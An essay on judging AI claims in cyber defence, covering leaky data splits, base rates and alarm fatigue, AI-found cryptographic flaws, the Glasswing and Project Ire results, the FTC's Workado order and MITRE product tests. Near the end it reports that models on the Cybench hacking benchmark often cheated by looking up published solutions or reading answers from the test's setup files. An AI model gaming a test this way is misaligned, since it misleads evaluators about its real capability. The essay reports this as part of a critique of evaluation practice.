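The easiest reform would be to require authors to state what they kept together when they split the data. Yu and colleagues argue that even "flow-level split" is too vague, because flows in the training and test data may come from the same computer. For each split, they count how many source addresses, address pairs and flows appear in both. This count takes little work and would have exposed the per-packet split immediately. Sharma and colleagues go further and publish a list of the examples on each side, with a digital fingerprint that lets readers confirm they have the same split. An automatic test checks that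 no identifier the split is meant to separate appears on both sides.

Sharma and colleagues also want every paper to include a table of their single-identifier probes. The probes are quick to run, and the software is public. Obtaining suitable data is harder. For example, the convenient version of CIC-IoT2023, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, leaves out addresses, ports and timestamps, and the version that includes them takes up 548 gigabytes. Reviewers would still have to judge which identifiers suit the intended use.

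Requiring simple baselines takes almost as little effort. Sharma and colleagues trained boosted trees on the first 20 packet sizes in about three seconds, while their own network took about a thousand seconds. A baseline would have made ET-BERT's result look less impressive, because a random forest scored 98.9% on TLS-120 under the per-packet split when it could use IP addresses, and still above 90% without them. But a reviewer would still have to find out why the test was so easy. The conflicting figures for FS-Net and AppScanner also show that requiring baselines helps little if authors run them badly.

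Pre-registration means recording a prediction and a test of it before running the experiment. It is most useful for catching wrong explanations. Sharma and colleagues' model was good at rejecting traffic from unknown applications, and they credited the special training they had designed for it. They had committed in advance to testing the model without this training. In that test, the model wrongly accepted 25% of unknown traffic, down from 34%, so the training had not produced the advantage. Five of their claims failed tests of this kind, and a paper that reports five failed claims is harder to publish where reviewers expect success.

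Planning a test in advance also forces authors to decide how many times to run it. Sharma and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare splits over repeated runs. With n paired runs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is

2^−(n−1)

With five runs, the p-value can't fall below 0.0625, so no difference, however large, could meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight runs allow a p-value as low as 0.0078. Pre-registration would not have prevented the leak, because researchers who believe a per-packet split is valid can register one.

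Refutation tracks would give critics a regular place to publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held a one-day workshop with a similar purpose in 2018. The workshop's page, *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* (2018), promised a record of bad practices that researchers should no longer accept. Its *Call for Papers* (2018) encouraged critics to propose solutions and warned that the workshop was not a venue for settling scores.

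A refutation takes much more work than a probe table. Olszewski and colleagues spent about eight person-years examining 744 papers, or roughly two and a half working days per paper, and they mostly did not assess whether the experiments were well designed. Authors who face a refutation also need time to check it and reply, and someone has to judge the dispute. Even then, a refutation may not stop a bad method from spreading. Smaldino and McElreath note that researchers often keep citing discredited work without knowing it has been discredited.

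## What the episode means for claims about AI in cyber defence

A network operator needs to know how many alarms a detector will raise each day and how many of them will be real. The operator can't work out either number from a reported accuracy of 99%, even if the test was sound, because both also depend on how rare attacks are.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious ones. That makes 99 real alarms a day. If the detector also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless flows, it raises about 100,000 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real is

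99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

A lower false-alarm rate helps a great deal, but the rate has to be very low before most alarms are worth reading.

| Harmless flows flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

On a benchmark where half the flows are malicious, the detector in the first row would score 99% on accuracy, precision and F1. On the working network, 999 of every 1,000 alarms it raised would be false. If it caught every attack instead of 99% of them, it would raise one more real alarm a day.

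Measuring a false-alarm rate this low also takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless flows, the usual 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. To support a claim of one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 harmless flows with no false alarms. Many flows in the public datasets are copies of each other, so a tester using those datasets would need more.

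In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about a much smaller system, with a few dozen users and a million log entries a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries, so that one entry in 50,000 was malicious. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could flag only one in 100,000 harmless entries. At the same false-alarm rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduced the share of real alarms only to 58%. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms were real, and Axelsson wrote that nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

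The number of false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson set the limit at half of all alarms. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

The calculation is too harsh in one respect, because it treats every flagged flow as a separate interruption. An attack often produces many flows, and a product can merge related alerts into one case. A detector can also be useful as a first filter. In the third row of the table, only 9% of alarms are real, but that is about 9,000 times the share of attacks among all flows, and a second, slower check could separate the real alarms from the false ones. An operator needs to know how many false cases reach a person each day.

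### Alert overload in practice

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. That is ten times worse than the first row of the table. One centre can't represent them all, and the percentage depends on what counts as an alert in its tools, but the imbalance Axelsson described clearly persists.

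Overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alert or read only those that a tool marks as severe, and a careful attacker can exploit either habit. False alarms can therefore cause analysts to miss attacks that the detector flagged. A detection rate measured without analysts does not include these misses.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI systems that filter, rank or explain alerts. Only a few had evidence from production use or a field trial, and most of the others relied on public benchmarks or simulations. AI may well relieve alert overload, but so far the evidence comes mainly from the kind of test that misled traffic researchers.

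### Claims that a direct test can settle

Some claims about AI and security don't depend on a dataset. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack reduces the expected computation needed to recover a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

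The smallest version of HAWK is weak enough for the attack to run from start to finish, so a sceptic can run it too. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers helped to verify the result. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) notes that they then withdrew the scheme.

Anthropic describes testing another of its attacks, on a weakened version of a cipher called LEA, by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it within a few hours. Real users' keys are also random, so the test keys represent them. Laboratory traffic, however, is not guaranteed to resemble a particular company's traffic.

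Some results in cryptography are harder to confirm. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a version of AES with seven of its ten rounds, making the attack 200 to 800 times faster. Nobody can run the attack, because it requires encrypting 2^105 chosen messages, so people have to check the mathematics instead. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers, neither a cryptographer, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

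| Claim | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This attack recovers keys | Run it on random keys | Whether anyone uses the scheme |
| This program has this flaw | Exploit the flaw in a running copy | Whether other protections block the exploit |
| This model finds 85% of flaws | Test it on known flaws | Whether flaws in other software are as easy to find |
| This detector catches 99% of attacks | Test it on traffic with known attacks | Whether other networks and attackers resemble the test |

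One tool can lead to both kinds of claim. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. That figure applies to CyberGym's flaws. Anyone can confirm a flaw that a model reports, but a count of confirmed flaws doesn't show how many the model missed.

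Attackers have an advantage over defenders because they know when they have succeeded. According to Security Today's (2026) report on a security vendor's benchmark, an attacker has a clear goal, such as taking control of a machine, while a defender has to reason from partial evidence without knowing how many malicious events there are to find.

Flaw reports also need real confirmation, because code that looks dangerous can be safe. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud division, tested 12 models on a benchmark of 14,822 code samples. Many of the safe samples contain a genuine vulnerability pattern and a protection that prevents anyone from exploiting it. Sometimes the protection is outside the code, for example in a network rule. The models produced many false positives. AWS had discarded samples that models classified easily,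 so the results don't give the error rate on ordinary code, but they do show why a list of suspected flaws is weaker evidence than a list of working exploits. According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, a fast tool that raises too many false alarms "doesn’t save time".

### From a confirmed flaw to a safer system

Confirming a flaw improves defence only after somebody fixes it and users install the fix. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws it finds itself to open-source projects and records them in a public ledger.

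The security firm VulnCheck examined the ledger seven months later. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), so about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings in the ledger, which gives a share of 0.6%. The larger total is a poor basis for judging maintainers, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

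VulnCheck's other counts are harder to discount. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic said in October that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand.

The ledger also omits some of the benefit. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism only partly justified. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Mythos on their own software and repair what they find without the repairs appearing in the ledger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that confirmed repairs had risen to 629 by the end of November, though some of that rise may come from better records instead of new repairs.

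So the flaws the project found are real, and the slow steps are now checking and repairing them. To judge whether the project has made software safer, an outsider would need to know how many repairs users have installed and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited. Of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of two that had been exploited. That small number could mean that the project finds unimportant flaws, or that it finds important ones before attackers do.

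### Project Ire in two tests

Detection claims are easier to judge when a company publishes results from both an easy test and a hard one. Microsoft did this in August 2025 for Project Ire, a prototype that uses language models and software analysis tools to decide whether a file is malicious. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports results on public collections of Windows drivers and on nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify. All the files in the second test were newer than the language models' training data.

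The last two rows of the table don't come from Microsoft. They follow from its published rates, and rounding makes them approximate.

| | Public drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Recall | 83% | 26% |
| Harmless files flagged | 2% | 4% |
| Malicious share of the test files | about half | just over half |
| Precision if 1% of files were malicious | about 30% | about 6% |

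Ire's recall fell from 83% on the drivers to 26% on the second set. Microsoft chose the second set because its other automated tools had failed on those files, so they were harder by design. The fall therefore doesn't show that Ire used a shortcut on the drivers, and 26% is not an estimate of its recall on all files. Finding a quarter of the malware that every other automated tool had missed could be very useful, since human experts would otherwise have had to examine all of it.

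Precision barely changed, mainly because malware made up about half of the files in both tests. The 89% figure is fair for a queue of suspicious files, but it would mislead a customer who ran Ire on every file on its computers. Malware would be a much smaller share of those files, so at the same error rates most alerts would be false alarms.

Microsoft published the lower figures alongside the higher ones and acknowledged that malware classification "lacks a computable validator", meaning that no program can confirm the verdict. Its later project page, *Project Ire*, repeats only the driver results, so a buyer who started there would see a recall of 83% and no mention of the harder test.

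### An advertised 98% and a regulator

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing on general content found 53%. The claim had the same form as many in traffic classification, although text detection isn't cyber defence.

The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only on academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a public analysis of the settlement, does not dispute that the model could classify academic text. Workado allegedly extended its claim to other kinds of text without evidence, much as a researcher might assume that a classifier's score on familiar servers holds for all servers.

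An FTC official said that the tool did "no better than a coin toss". The published analysis is less clear, because it describes the 53% as accuracy on AI-generated text. If the test included no human writing, 53% is a detection rate, and comparing it with a coin toss would also require the false-alarm rate. Either way, the claim of 98% accuracy across all types of text would be unsupported.

Under the order, which the FTC later made final, Workado may advertise how well its detectors work only if it has evidence, when it makes the claim, that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making the claim. CyberScoop reported that the company did not formally admit wrongdoing.

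The settlement binds one company and covers only tools that detect AI-generated content, so it doesn't set a standard for intrusion detectors. But the law behind it is a general ban on deceptive practices, and policymakers could add the same requirement to government purchasing rules for security products. Recent evidence is especially important for these products because a protocol change can make last year's test obsolete.

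### What independent product tests add

MITRE, a US non-profit, has tested commercial security products every year since 2019. Its staff imitate the methods of a real attack group and record which steps each product detects or blocks. Because the tests examine whole products, they are closer to what a buyer needs to know than a score on a public dataset is. They mostly cover activity on computers instead of network traffic.

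Even so, vendors have drawn different conclusions from the same results. MITRE publishes detailed findings but does not rank the products. After the 2023 round, Palo Alto Networks presented itself as the only vendor with a perfect score. According to Techzine, CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%, because they used a looser definition of detecting an attack step. A Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only part of its results, used unrealistic settings, or treated the test as a contest.

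A perfect detection score also leaves out false alarms. MITRE's William Booth said after the 2024 round that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. One of the 2025 tests consisted entirely of harmless activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from three of the 11 vendors blocked some of it, and that in the attack scenarios some products raised a handful of alerts while others raised hundreds. MITRE dropped another test because the malicious actions were too hard to distinguish from an administrator's ordinary work, so even the people who stage an attack may struggle to define the right answer.

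Participation in MITRE's evaluations has fallen from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) gives other possible reasons. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, conceded that the test may have become too hard, and a product manager at another vendor pointed to the test's recording of alert volumes, which began in 2024. Industry critics said companies had been spending heavily on the test for publicity.

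The vendors who left did not necessarily have something to hide. Palo Alto Networks has since joined PIVOT, a new programme run by the British testing company SE Labs, along with CrowdStrike, Sophos and others. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes results in January 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*).

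Voluntary tests still leave a gap in what buyers can learn. AV-Comparatives lists nine products that passed its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) and keeps the failures private. A buyer who can't find a product on the list doesn't know whether it failed or never entered.

### Does the episode discredit AI defence?

The collapse of the traffic scores doesn't justify distrusting every claim about AI in security. When a test turns out to be faulty, the claim it supported goes back to being untested, and an untested detector may be good. Some traffic classifiers did well after researchers repaired the tests. The HAWK attack doesn't depend on a benchmark, and Project Ire produced a strong enough case against one piece of malware for Microsoft to block it automatically.

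Abandoning machine learning would not remove the base-rate problem either, because Axelsson's calculation applies to any detector, including one built from hand-written rules. The inflated scores may have misled researchers more than operators. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite evidence that only a fraction of network monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s.

A buyer can accept all this and still turn a product down, because it is reasonable to expect the seller, who is asking for money, to supply the missing evidence. But a policymaker who treats a lack of good evidence that a tool works as proof that it doesn't could discourage useful tools. Success at other tasks is no substitute for the missing evidence. A model's skill at breaking signature schemes, for example, is weak evidence of how often it will mistake a software update for an attack.

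### Would stronger models make the episode irrelevant?

The opposite reaction is that ET-BERT and its rivals were small models from an earlier period, and that today's models no longer have their problems. This is partly right, since a current model can investigate an alarm by reading logs and looking up the software involved, which no traffic classifier could do.

Suppose such a model reviews the alarms in the third row of the table, 99 real and about 1,000 false. If it keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, analysts receive about 94 real alarms and 10 false ones, so 90% are real instead of 9%. This is the strongest argument for expecting better models to reduce the false-alarm problem. But the 95% and 99% are invented, and a vendor would have to measure the actual rates on real alarms. The false alarms that reach the second model are harmless flows that the first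 has already misclassified as malicious, so they may be harder than average to classify, like the safe code in the AWS benchmark.

A stronger model doesn't fix a weak test. With a per-packet split, a lookup table scores close to 100%, so a much better model could hardly score higher. Stronger models may also be better at exploiting a test's faults. CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* cites a finding that more than a third of successful results on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, involved cheating, across nearly every model assessed. For example, models looked up published accounts of the attacks or read answers from the files that set up the test.

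Recent progress in cryptography does not support the claim that classifiers learn from ciphertext. The attack on AES works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and needs an impossible number of chosen messages, whereas someone watching a network sees a limited amount of traffic encrypted with all ten. If a future model broke the full cipher, the consequences would go far beyond traffic classification, and whoever discovered the break could prove it by decrypting something.

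### The evidence a detection claim needs

A useful claim about a detector might read like this invented example. In March 2027, the detector ran on three company networks that had supplied none of its training data. It found 90 of 100 attacks staged by an outside team and sent analysts 40 false alarms a day for every 10 million flows. A rule that only counted packets found 60 of those attacks with the same number of false alarms.

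The networks and the date come first because they determine what the other numbers apply to. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that the same attack will probably produce different traffic on different networks. Testing on sites that supplied no training data, as medical researchers do with outside hospitals, shows whether the detector still works despite these differences. Three sites can't represent every network, but they can show how much the results vary if the vendor reports a figure for each site and not just the average. The test traffic should also be recorded after all the training data, over a period long enough to include ordinary events such as software updates.

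A buyer can measure false alarms per day by running the product on its own network for a few weeks, without letting it block anything, and having analysts check the alarms. This is easier than it may seem, because the analysts don't need to label the millions of flows that raised no alarm. The trial measures their workload directly, so the buyer doesn't have to assume how common attacks are.

The same trial can't give the detection rate, because nobody knows how many real attacks the product missed. The invented claim therefore uses staged attacks. Detecting 90 of the 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 94%, even if the staged attacks are a fair sample of real ones. They may not be, so the vendor should describe them and say who chose them.

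The simple baseline has to be tested on the same attacks and networks as the product, with its threshold set to produce the same number of false alarms. Otherwise the baseline could look worse only because its threshold was stricter. If the expensive product detects hardly any more attacks than the packet count, either the product adds little or the staged attacks were too easy, and the buyer needs a harder test before paying for it.

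An independent tester should choose the attacks and withhold the answers from the vendor, as AWS does with its benchmark's labels. The tester should also publish the results of every product that enters, including those that fail, and agree to this with the vendors before anyone knows the scores.
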